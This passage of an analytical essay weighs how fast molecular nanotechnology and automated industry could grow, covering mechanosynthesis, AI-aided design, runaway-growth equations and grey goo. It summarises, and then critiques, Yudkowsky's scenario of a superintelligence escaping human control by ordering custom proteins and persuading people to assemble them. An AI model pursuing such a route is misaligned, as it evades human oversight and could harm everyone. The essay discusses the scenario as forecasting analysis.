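The company released the papers as preprints, before any journal had reviewed them. Blue and colleagues asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to simulate reviewers' comments, but this doesn't replace review by independent experts. None of the papers reports a replication by another laboratory, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the open questions. An outside group would need the specially made probes and molecules to repeat the work. Until one does, the success rates depend on the company's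 interpretation of its own images.

### What a 93 per cent success rate means

A 93 per cent success rate is good for a single chemical reaction but too low for a factory that has to perform the reaction many times. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. At 93 per cent, ten steps all succeed 48 per cent of the time, and a hundred steps all succeed 0.07 per cent of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts.

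Building a cube of 100 million atoms two at a time would take 50 million transfers, and for half of the cubes to be perfect, no more than about one transfer in 72 million could fail. About one in 15 fails now, so the failure rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly five million. Even the perfect record of the tool for removing silicon is weak evidence that it could achieve such a low rate, because a tool that fails 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

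If the researchers could repair nine out of ten failures, the effective success rate per step would rise from 93 to 99.3 per cent, and a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed without error about half the time. They already check for errors by taking images before and after each transfer, but correction has barely begun. In one case, Blue and colleagues found a silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface and removed it with another tool. A misplaced carbon pair would probably be harder to remove, because it forms strong bonds with the silicon beneath it.

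### What is still missing

Reliability is only one of the differences between these experiments and a molecular factory. The others include:

- **Speed:** Drexler's designs call for about a million operations a second from each arm. In the experiments, a single transfer involves several approaches and an image after each. Even at one transfer a minute, the 50 million for the small cube would take 95 years.
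- **Temperature:** The company has placed carbon only at 4 kelvin, and has removed silicon at up to 77 kelvin. In a warmer machine, the tools would vibrate more and the products might rearrange themselves.
- **Three-dimensional structures:** The longest carbon chain has four atoms and lies across the surface. Nobody has used these tools to build a ring, a branched structure or a second layer, all of which would be necessary to make a solid like diamond.
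- **Tool recharging:** Each molecule delivers its carbon once, and the researchers then move to another. A factory would have to reload its tools or keep replacing them.
- **Parallel operation:** The microscope performs one operation at a time. Zyvex Labs, an American nanotechnology company, argues that getting huge numbers of devices to work together would take at least as much development as the individual arm.
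- **A working machine:** No one has made a bearing, a motor or an arm by mechanosynthesis, let alone a device that could make another.

The last of these matters most for the machine-building chain. People make the probes with chipmaking methods, synthesise the tools in a chemistry laboratory and operate the microscope. The experiments are evidence that controlled bonding is possible, but the system supplies almost none of what it needs.

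### The wet route

Drexler's 1981 proposal began with molecules in water, where chemists have made more progress towards building moving parts and producing structures in large numbers. Much of this work uses DNA. Two strands bind strongly only if their sequences match, so a designer can choose sequences that fold into a particular shape. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology used about 200 short strands to fold one long strand into flat shapes roughly 100 nanometres wide. This method, called DNA origami, makes billions of copies at once in a single test tube.

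DNA structures can also move. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a DNA platform with an arm 25 nanometres long. Electric fields could swing the arm to a chosen position within milliseconds and make it carry molecules or tiny particles. It moved much faster than earlier DNA devices, but it did not place individual atoms.

In 2017 researchers at New York University achieved a form of copying, using DNA "rafts" as templates on which other rafts lined up and joined in the same pattern. Twenty-four cycles of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light produced more than seven million copies. But the researchers supplied the rafts ready-made, like the cubes in the Cornell robots.

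Other chemists make molecular machines without DNA. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a ring that moves along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them. About 10¹⁸ of these machines worked at the same time and produced milligrams of the product. Adding each amino acid took hours, far longer than a ribosome takes. The machine removes the amino acids from its thread as it goes, so it can work only once.

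These methods work in parallel and don't need extreme cold, so they avoid two of the difficulties that CBN Nano Technologies faces. Their main disadvantage is that their materials are soft. DNA stretches roughly 3,000 times as easily as diamond. If heat typically moved the tip of a diamond arm 0.02 nanometres off target, it would move the tip of a DNA arm of the same shape more than one nanometre, which is several times the distance between neighbouring atoms. A DNA device can bring two molecules close enough to react, but which atoms bond depends on the molecules themselves.

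Chemists made the rigid tools in the Canadian experiments using ordinary chemistry in solution, so the wet and dry routes already overlap at one point. But nobody has yet demonstrated a soft molecular machine that can build a hard one.

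## How far could AI shorten the road to nanoscale manufacturing?

A molecular factory would need many kinds of parts that nobody has made yet. Researchers would have to design, simulate and make each one, then measure the result and correct whatever went wrong. AI is speeding up all of these steps, but so far it has helped much more with design than with laboratory work.

### The limit from laboratory work

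Suppose that laboratory work takes 60 per cent of a project's time. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 60 per cent as long as before, so it would be only 1.7 times faster. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

S = 1/(f + (1 − f)/k)

where S is how many times faster the whole project becomes, f is the share of time that laboratory work took at first, and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. With f at 0.6 and k at only 10, S is already 1.6. Even infinitely fast thinking would add very little to that.

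The limit assumes that the laboratory runs the same experiments at the same speed. If AI also made laboratory work three times as fast, the project would be five times as fast. If better designs then halved the number of experiments, the project would be ten times as fast. So a forecast depends mostly on how many experiments the project needs and how long they take.

### Designing proteins and chips

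AI has made the most difference in protein design. For decades designers struggled to find chains of amino acids that would fold into the shapes they wanted. AI programs can now predict the shape of a given chain and suggest chains for a given shape.

In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen molecule. They made and tested designs for 12 targets. On average 46 per cent of the designs worked, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target. With earlier methods, researchers often had to screen thousands of candidates for one target.

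Chai Discovery reported in the same year that its model had designed antibodies for 52 targets. The company found a working design for half of the targets after testing at most 20 for each. A round of design and testing took less than two weeks. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that design is no longer the slow part of this kind of work.

Enzymes are harder to design because they have to guide a reaction as well as hold a molecule. Anna Lauko and colleagues (2025) used AI to design enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond in several steps. In crystals of the finished enzymes, the protein chains matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres on average. Drexler says a machine needs roughly this precision when it brings reactive molecules together. But a crystal structure shows average positions, and at room temperature the atoms of a working protein keep moving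 around them.

In these projects, people chose the targets, decided what counted as success and organised the laboratory work. The products bind to a molecule or speed up a reaction. None is an arm that can carry out a programmed series of reactions.

AI also helps design the computer chips that would control small machines. Google says its program AlphaChip arranged 25 sections of a 2024 chip with 6.2 per cent less wiring than human experts did, though outside researchers have disputed how well the method compares with others. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit, and engineers added the simpler version to the design of a future chip after checking that it still worked. People still specified the chips and did most of the design. Faster design would also not shorten the time an advanced chip spends in the factory, which is about three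 months.

### Simulating them

A simulation that was accurate enough could replace many experiments. The laws that govern chemical bonds are known, but their equations can be solved exactly only for the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations.

The most popular method is density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. In its standard form, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take one minute, 1,000 take 17 hours and 10,000 take almost two years. Just 2,500 carbon atoms have 10,000 bonding electrons, and the small cube in Drexler's designs has 100 million atoms. The computing time of more accurate methods grows even faster. If a method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and its time grows with the fourth power of their number, 10,000 electrons would take 19,000 years.

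AI can avoid much of this computation by learning from existing calculations. In 2025 Meta and several partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million such calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. A model trained on this kind of data can predict the forces between atoms about 10,000 times faster than the original method. But it also reproduces the original method's errors, and it may be wrong about arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data.

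These errors matter more for some parts than others. In the online article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. This is plausible for a stiff bearing, because a designer can leave a margin for error. But the usual software for simulating moving parts treats chemical bonds as permanent, so it can't predict reactions that make or break them. In the Canadian experiments with carbon, calculations slightly favoured the wrong outcome. The researchers learned the actual outcome from the experiment, though more computing power might have given the right answer.

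### Making, measuring and correcting

An autonomous laboratory connects AI to robots that mix, heat and measure samples. The AI chooses an experiment, the robots run it, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one.

Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois described such a system for improving enzymes in 2025. In four rounds over four weeks, it made and tested fewer than 500 variants of each of two enzymes. It increased one activity of the first enzyme about 16-fold and the second enzyme's activity at neutral pH about 26-fold. People supplied the original enzymes and a test the robots could use to score each variant. A robot arm for molecules would be harder to improve this way, because nobody has a starting version that works even slightly.

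In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment. The AI model GPT-5 chose more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. The best mixture reduced the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and supervised the work. The saving is useful, but it came from varying a process that already worked.

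AI can also shorten the experiments themselves. At North Carolina State University, Milad Abolhasani's group built a laboratory that keeps chemicals flowing and measures them continuously, so it doesn't have to wait for one reaction to finish before starting another. In 2025 they reported collecting at least ten times as much data as with their earlier method. This works well for fast reactions in liquids, but it wouldn't help a microscope that has to touch one molecule at a time.

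For such microscopes, AI can take over some of the operator's decisions. Nian Wu and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland reported in 2025 that their system could find molecules on a gold surface, choose where to place the tip and what voltage to apply, and remove bromine atoms from hundreds of them. People had to prepare the surface and train the system, and the microscope still had to scan. If scanning takes eight minutes of a ten-minute operation, instant decisions would make the operation at most 1.25 times faster.

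Correcting errors depends on reading the measurements properly. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists examined its X-ray data and concluded that it had found no new materials. A fast laboratory that misreads its results can run many more experiments based on the mistake.

### What happened with diamond

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Most of its members worked on theory and produced detailed designs for tools that would place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Only one group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried to do the experiments.

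Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. Good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare, and whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They made much better progress after switching to silicon, where they could often repair the tip in place by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage.

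More designs for carbon tools would not have helped. AI could have run the microscope day and night, and might have learned to repair the tip faster, but somebody would still have had to prepare the diamond. But a better planner might have chosen silicon at the start and saved most of the ten months. AI could reduce laboratory time by choosing better experiments, even if it couldn't make any single experiment faster.

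Drexler's online article argues that AI protein design has removed the obstacle that blocked his 1981 route for forty years. He accepts that a long chain of developments remains, including several more generations of materials and devices, but he expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace. He is right about the first step, because researchers can now design in weeks proteins that would once have taken years. There is much less evidence for his expectation about the later steps, and the history of the diamond project counts against it, because design there was ahead of the experiments from the beginning.

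### Could a superintelligence skip most of the experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the boldest claim about speed. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a superintelligence could escape its dependence on human industry by emailing DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then paying or persuading somebody to mix the proteins. The proteins would join into a simple factory, which would build harder and more capable machines. A comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay by a physicist who writes as titotal, quotes a version from about ten years earlier, in which sound would control the first machines.

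Yudkowsky supports this with two successes of narrower AI. AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and AlphaFold 2 made progress on protein folding that sceptics had thought beyond even a superintelligence. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, which isn't true of chemistry. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, and no comparable collection exists for molecular machines. Yudkowsky himself says that AI couldn't learn to build nanotechnology from a million failed attempts, because they would be too expensive, so its skill would have to carry over from other tasks.

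Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the point about laboratory work in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that AIs could get more out of old data, run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or invent faster equipment. They add that an AI with ten plausible theories could build a device that would work under any of them.

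Some of these methods are clearly useful, and protein laboratories already test many designs at once. Building a device that works under every theory is harder. Ten theories are manageable, but ten separate uncertainties with two possible answers each give 1,024 combinations.

The page's example of removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which finished in thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. Better equipment evidently made a big difference near the end, but researchers had to develop it first, and the project was only about 13 per cent shorter than planned.

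*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a forum post, gives a good reason to expect many experiments, which is that nobody has a catalogue of how molecular parts behave. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested its chips and described exactly how they behave.

A rough calculation shows how much a catalogue would help. Suppose a simple protein machine has 20 new parts and each design has a 46 per cent chance of working, which is BindCraft's average. If the designer assembles one version of each part without testing them first, the chance that all 20 work is about one in five million. If the designer first makes ten versions of each part and tests them separately, the chance of finding a working version of every part is about 96 per cent. That takes 200 tests, which a laboratory could run all at once.

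The calculation is optimistic in treating every attempt as independent, and parts that work separately may still fail together. Even so, it suggests that Yudkowsky is wrong to expect success from a single order of proteins, unless a superintelligence could predict far better than any present system. But his critics can't assume that the work would take decades. The time needed depends on how many rounds must be done in sequence, and skilled design could reduce that number.

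Titotal doubts that AI would speed up the work enough. In the 2023 essay, titotal guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if they were possible at all. AI would speed up some calculations, but people would still have to order equipment, prepare samples and find out why experiments failed. Robots could do much of this, but somebody would have to build the robotic laboratory first. The Illinois and Ginkgo systems show that such laboratories are practical for work with liquids, but no comparable laboratory yet exists for building with a scanning microscope.

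### How much better than biology?

Jake Cannell, a machine-learning researcher, makes a different objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), arguing that cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy that physics allows. If so, no superintelligence could build replicators much more energy-efficient than bacteria.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, argues the opposite. Evolution can work only through small changes that are useful at every step, so it can't start a design over from scratch. Even a large benefit, such as a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Proteins suit evolution because relatively weak forces hold their folds together, so a small change can easily produce a slightly different shape, but an engineer could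 choose stronger materials.

Cannell's claim seems too broad, because efficiency in copying DNA doesn't imply efficiency in everything else. Crops typically store only about 1 per cent of the energy in sunlight, while ordinary solar panels convert about 20 per cent. Energy efficiency is also only one measure of a machine. As one commenter pointed out in a discussion of Cannell's views on the brain, a jet may use more energy per kilometre than a bird, but it is faster and carries people.

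Even if Cannell is right, his argument limits how good the machines could be, not how soon somebody could build them. Algae can double in less than a day, so machines no more efficient than algae could still multiply much faster than factories. The argument does weaken the case that the machines would greatly outperform living things.

The website also points out that cells use soft proteins to make hard materials such as bone and wood. This matters for Drexler's route, which has to get from soft machines to hard ones. But in bone, the proteins provide a framework and the right chemical conditions for mineral crystals to grow, and the cell doesn't place each atom. This is evidence that soft machinery can make a hard material, but not that it can make a hard machine with every atom in a chosen place.

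### Robots first or nanotechnology first?

Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill place atomically precise manufacturing after robot factories in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, as does the research note on the industrial explosion. The need for experiments supports this order, because robots could build and run thousands of laboratories, and a larger industry could supply the laboratories with more vacuum chambers, microscopes and computers.

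Research doesn't need a whole robot economy, though. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order, and AI could tell human technicians what to do. If the route through proteins works, a few hundred well-equipped laboratories might be enough to develop the first machines. Whether those machines came before or after robots transformed industry would then depend on how long the research took. In Binder's model with realistic construction delays, the electricity supply takes about four years to double once full automation is possible, so three years of research would finish before that transformation and fifteen years would finish long after it.

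Robots would probably have to come earlier if the scanning-microscope route were the only one that worked. That route needs custom equipment and very cold vacuum chambers, and each microscope works on one object at a time. A thousand microscopes could test a thousand designs at once, but they couldn't build a single part a thousand times faster.

A working molecular machine would also be far from a molecular industry, which would at first depend on ordinary factories for its supplies. Nanotechnology could therefore arrive first in the laboratory, while robots have the first large effect on production.

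### Forecasts

Past forecasts were much too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler had been giving a rough date of 2015 for molecular nanotechnology. He himself guessed it would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have many tools building complex structures in parallel by 2023 and factories on the market by 2030. CBN Nano Technologies reported placing its first few pairs of carbon atoms only in 2026. The economist Robin Hanson was more cautious, and guessed in 2013 that something like Drexler's technology was 100 to 300 years away.

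None of these dates assumed that superhuman AI would do the research. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, does assume this, and expects a large population of such systems to develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The research institute Epoch AI quotes her forecast in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it does AI research, but notes that hardly anyone has estimated how difficult the technologies would be to develop.

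Open Philanthropy found little agreement on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. A forecast for a particular year has to combine several guesses. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do all research arrives in time, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that such AI would then finish the work by that year. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of getting the technology this way. If the last guess were 4 per cent, the result would be 1 per cent, and the evidence so far is too weak to rule out either result.

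Epoch AI proposes working on that last guess directly. A researcher would define the technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. If a billion AI systems with the skills of top human experts could develop the technology in a few years, more intelligent systems could too. The only public example of this approach Epoch AI could think of was Binder's study of fast-growing solar power.

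## When would steady doubling become a runaway, and what would stop it?

An industry that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. Binder's calculations for present methods describe this kind of steady growth. For growth to run away, the machines would have to keep getting cheaper to make, so that each doubling took less time than the last.

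### The runaway equation

If machines become twice as easy to make, an industry can make twice as many in a year, and its growth rate doubles. Forethought uses this relation to estimate how growth might speed up. Suppose machines become twice as easy to make after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. These stages last 3 years, 1.5 years, 0.75 years and so on, so the total never exceeds six years, however many stages there are.

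In practice, costs would fall gradually. If the growth rate doubles after every k doublings of the stock, then

g = g₀(N/N₀)^(1/k)

where N is the stock of machines, g is its growth rate, and N₀ and g₀ are their values at the start. Since dN/dt = gN, the stock after a time t is

N = N₀/(1 − g₀t/k)^k

The expression in brackets reaches zero when t = k/g₀, and N becomes infinite. If the doubling time is one year at the start, g₀ is ln 2, or 0.69 a year. With k = 3, N becomes infinite after 3/0.69 = 4.3 years. This is earlier than six years because costs start to fall at once rather than only after the third doubling.

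No stock of machines can become infinite, so the date only marks a point by which the equation must have stopped being true. A day and a half before it, the stock would be a billion times its original size and doubling in under nine hours, less time than many parts would spend on a truck. The date is also no evidence that growth would accelerate, because any fixed k produces one. Even k = 100 does, 144 years away. What matters is how large k is and how long it would stay the same.

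### Evidence from experience curves

An experience curve gives a value for k, because it shows how much a product's cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. If the cost falls by 21 per cent each time, three doublings halve it. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other products. The last column of this table shows when the runaway equation would diverge if all of industry improved at that product's rate, starting from a one-year doubling time.

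| Field | Doublings that halve the cost (k) | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.6 years |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 2.9 to 7.2 years |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 1.4 to 14 years |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 2.9 to 14 years |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 2.9 to 14 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 4.3 years |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 3 to 4 months |

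They conclude that the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This estimate leaves out the slower half of the ranges for chemicals and energy, although an automated industry would need a lot of both.

The first four rows come from a 2013 paper by Béla Nagy and colleagues, who compared ways of forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Experience curves gave the best forecasts, but a rule based only on the passage of time did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew at a fairly steady rate, so each doubling took about the same time. The difference matters for a runaway because if costs halve every ten years however much people produce, an industry that doubles every year would double ten times before its costs halved, and building machines faster wouldn't bring the next halving any closer.

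The other three rows come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than production. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. This equals k = 3 only if research grows as fast as industry does.

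### Would costs keep falling?

Binder dismisses the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, because his calculation assumes no research. That is a good defence of steady doubling, but a runaway needs new ideas. If research effort stayed fixed and improvements got harder with each doubling of productivity by as much as Bloom's figures suggest, each halving of costs would take about eight times as long as the last. If the first took five years, the second would take 40.

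If AI researchers and their laboratories multiply along with the machines, however, the extra effort makes up for the harder problems, and growth follows the runaway equation with k = 3. So harder ideas would prevent a runaway only if research couldn't expand as fast as industry, or if the problems got harder more quickly than they have in the past. For example, if the first halving of costs took three doublings, the second took six and the third took twelve, each halving would take three years. Growth would still speed up, but the equation would never diverge.

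Some costs can't fall much further. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore into metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice this minimum, and that the ratio has hardly changed in decades. More production experience could therefore halve the energy needed to make these metals only once more. Manufacturers could also save energy by using less metal in each machine, but only up to a point, because every machine needs some metal.

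A single essential part whose cost never falls could stop the acceleration. Suppose this part makes up a tenth of the original cost of new equipment, and the other nine-tenths follows an experience curve. The total cost can't drop below a tenth of its original value, so the growth rate can't rise above ten times its original value. An industry that at first doubled every year would level off at one doubling every five weeks. Delays have a similar effect. If each machine had to wait six months before starting work, making machines 64 times cheaper would only reduce the doubling time from a year to seven weeks.

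Past economic growth looks more like a series of steady rates than a continuous runaway. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of world production into periods of hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a roughly steady rate in each period, about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson concluded that this weakly suggests another period, with a doubling time measured in days, might begin within a century. The pattern includes only two changes of rate, and most of the data are guesses about prehistory, so it is poor evidence for a particular speed. But it shows how growth could become much faster and then settle at a new steady rate.

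### How much room is there on Earth?

Even if k stayed constant, doubling would become a runaway only if it happened enough times for the growth to become extreme. Forethought estimates how many machines sunlight could power. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Five per cent of that, or 10¹⁶ watts, could power 10¹⁴ robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses. That is roughly 12,000 robots for every person alive.

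Davidson and Hadshar start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the stock could grow a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. They assume an initial doubling time of a year and extend the experience curves through all 30 doublings. The final doubling time is then a few days if k is 5, a few hours if k is 3, and less than a second if k is 1. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust the other two very far.

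Forethought's energy estimate of 10¹⁶ watts is slightly too high, but by less than one doubling. Do the Math, a blog on energy and growth, calculates that solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would supply about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts if they covered all the land on Earth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* gives 6 × 10¹⁵ watts.

The starting point is a much bigger problem because, unlike robots, the mines, power stations and factories that would have to grow with them are already common. The world already uses roughly 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10¹³ watts), so even 10¹⁶ watts would allow total energy use to grow only about 560 times, or a little over nine doublings. If industry's energy use grows in step with its output, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks with k = 3, or to three or four months with k = 5. Davidson and Hadshar warn that they left out factories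 and infrastructure, and including them seems to remove most of the acceleration they found.

If industry doubled steadily once a year, it would reach the energy limit after nine doublings, in about nine years. With k = 3, it would take just under four years. So even without acceleration, an automated industry could use up the available sunlight within a decade.

Materials could run short earlier. Binder estimates that his thin-film solar system would need 884 million tonnes of copper for every 10¹⁵ watts, and puts the world's copper resources at 1,500 million tonnes. He writes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land, but his figures put that limit at just over a quarter of the land. Engineers could use aluminium for some of the wiring, so a copper shortage would be more likely to slow growth than stop it.

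Heat sets another limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If nuclear reactors supplied the 10¹⁶ watts, they would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That would warm the planet far more than doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which traps about four watts per square metre. Solar power would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels absorb more than pale desert. Machines in space could avoid these limits, but an industry would have to be built there first.

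### Comparisons with living things

Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Davidson and Hadshar wanted examples with brains, since the machines would have to do complicated work. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

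The animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't set a maximum speed, because nothing in evolution required the fastest possible design. They also start with ready-made food, whereas an industry has to start with ore.

Doubling time may also depend on size. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that organisms' reproduction time increases with the fourth root of their mass. If a one-milligram fly doubles in two days, a 300-gram rat should take about 47 days, which is close to Forethought's figure. By the same rule, a 100-tonne animal, as heavy as NASA's proposed lunar seed, would take a little over three years. An industry with chip plants and steelworks would weigh much more. The rule is about animals and may not apply to machines, but it makes the rat a poor model for a whole industry.

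Calculations based on energy are more useful. Binder's thin-film solar system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. If making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, this would fall to a little over three days. So even perfect chemical processing would speed up this part of the chain only about threefold. There would still be some delay because solar farms produce nothing at night.

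Binder expects much the same limit for nanotechnology. Molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it over long distances would still need batteries and cables, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae can double in a couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity or build large structures.

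Drexler's one-hour factory doesn't contradict this, because it gets its power from outside. Suppose it takes 100 megajoules to make each kilogram of factory. If one kilogram of factory doubled every hour, the thirty-first doubling would need more power than the world now uses. Growth would then slow to the rate at which somebody could build power stations. An early assembler design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would use about 40 to 150 times as much energy per kilogram, so it would reach that point five to seven hours earlier.

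### Grey goo

"Runaway" can also mean loss of control, and this doesn't require accelerating growth. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* describes a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds while floating in a bottle of chemicals. The doubling time never shortens, yet after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals hadn't run out long before.

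In the same book, Drexler warned about replicators that didn't need the bottle. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the grey goo problem and thought it could start with a laboratory accident.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment), made the first detailed estimate of how fast this could happen. He assumed the simplest such replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, a single one could convert all the carbon in living things within about two hours.

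Distance and a shortage of sulphur would slow a runaway. Replicators drifting at the speed of the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth from one place, though releasing them at 10,000 places could reduce this to six hours. The published designs use sulphur, and living matter contains very little of it. This could make copying up to 41 times slower, though better designs might avoid the problem.

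Heat is a more general limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. Converting all the carbon in living things into replicators would release about 10²³ joules. If this took 20 months, the average power would be over a hundred times current world use, and Freitas calculated that the planet would warm by about 4 °C. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect, so he concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond.

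That conclusion is too reassuring. McCluskey objected that the replicators could kill living things by cutting them up, without converting all of them. In one of his examples, they convert a tenth of the material and store the rest, which could make the destruction about ten times faster for the same amount of heat. In an online discussion of the paper, a contributor called Hal considered replicators that spread widely before anyone noticed. By his reading of Freitas's equations, they would warm the Earth by 4 °C after converting only a millionth of all living matter. Six or seven more doublings would bring it to 100 °C within minutes.

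Thermometers would give too little warning in that case, but chemical tests might detect replicators at a millionth of the mass of living matter, which is about five million tonnes, or roughly 30 milligrams per square metre of land. Freitas's figures also suggest that the replicators would run short of energy. Living matter yields about 10 megajoules per kilogram, and making a kilogram of replicators would take ten times that. Without another source of energy, they could therefore convert only about a tenth of living matter, though that would still do serious harm.

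By 2004 Drexler no longer considered such replicators necessary, and he and Phoenix argued for fixed factories in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described systems that don't replicate themselves as a simpler and more efficient way to make things. A desktop factory can't spread across a field because it needs purified chemicals and mains electricity.

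Designers could also deliberately make the machines depend on outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes machines that can't copy themselves unless they are given an essential material or instruction. Incomplete closure, usually an obstacle, would then be a safety measure. A limit on how many copies each machine can make would have to be strict, because machines that each make two copies before wearing out still double in number every generation.

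Freitas agreed that replicators that could eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. But somebody might build them deliberately, and a safe factory could make this easier. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* therefore argues that any factory in widespread use must have limits on what it can make. The limits would have to cover making other factories too, because an unrestricted factory could make anything, including more unrestricted factories.

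### Could people choose to stop?

People could limit growth long before the machines ran out of sunlight, but Binder doubts that regulation could do more than slow an automated industry. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines.

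A runaway would make restraint harder, because a head start would become more valuable. If two countries both double their industry every year and one starts six months earlier, its industry stays 1.4 times as large as its rival's. If both follow the runaway equation with k = 3, the early starter's industry is again about 1.4 times as large at first, but four times as large once its rival has been growing for three years. Governments would therefore find it easier to agree on limits before growth sped up.

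The same competition is a reason to want an agreement. Two rivals who each reinvest everything for fear of the other both give up consumption, and neither gains an advantage. If both agree to reinvest half, they stay level and their people are better off. The agreement would need inspections, but large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because an industry can't double several times without new mines, power stations and factories, many of which satellites could see.

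A small group of countries could also limit supplies by withholding the machines that make advanced chips. Binder himself mentions that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. This is evidence that a government can act quickly, but not that it could maintain a restriction for decades against determined rivals.

Limits on nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent. Treaties and inspections are part of the reason that only nine countries have these weapons, although many more could build them. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a robot factory would pay for itself, so a permanent worldwide ban on automated industry would be much harder to maintain. A limit on how fast automated industry grows seems more realistic, because countries could accept it and still get richer.

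The public may also lose control of the choice. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. Binder warns that full automation would end this dependence, much as oil income already allows some rulers to ignore their people. If so, citizens would have more power to demand limits on growth before machines took over production than afterwards.

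## Could narrow AI drive the whole chain?

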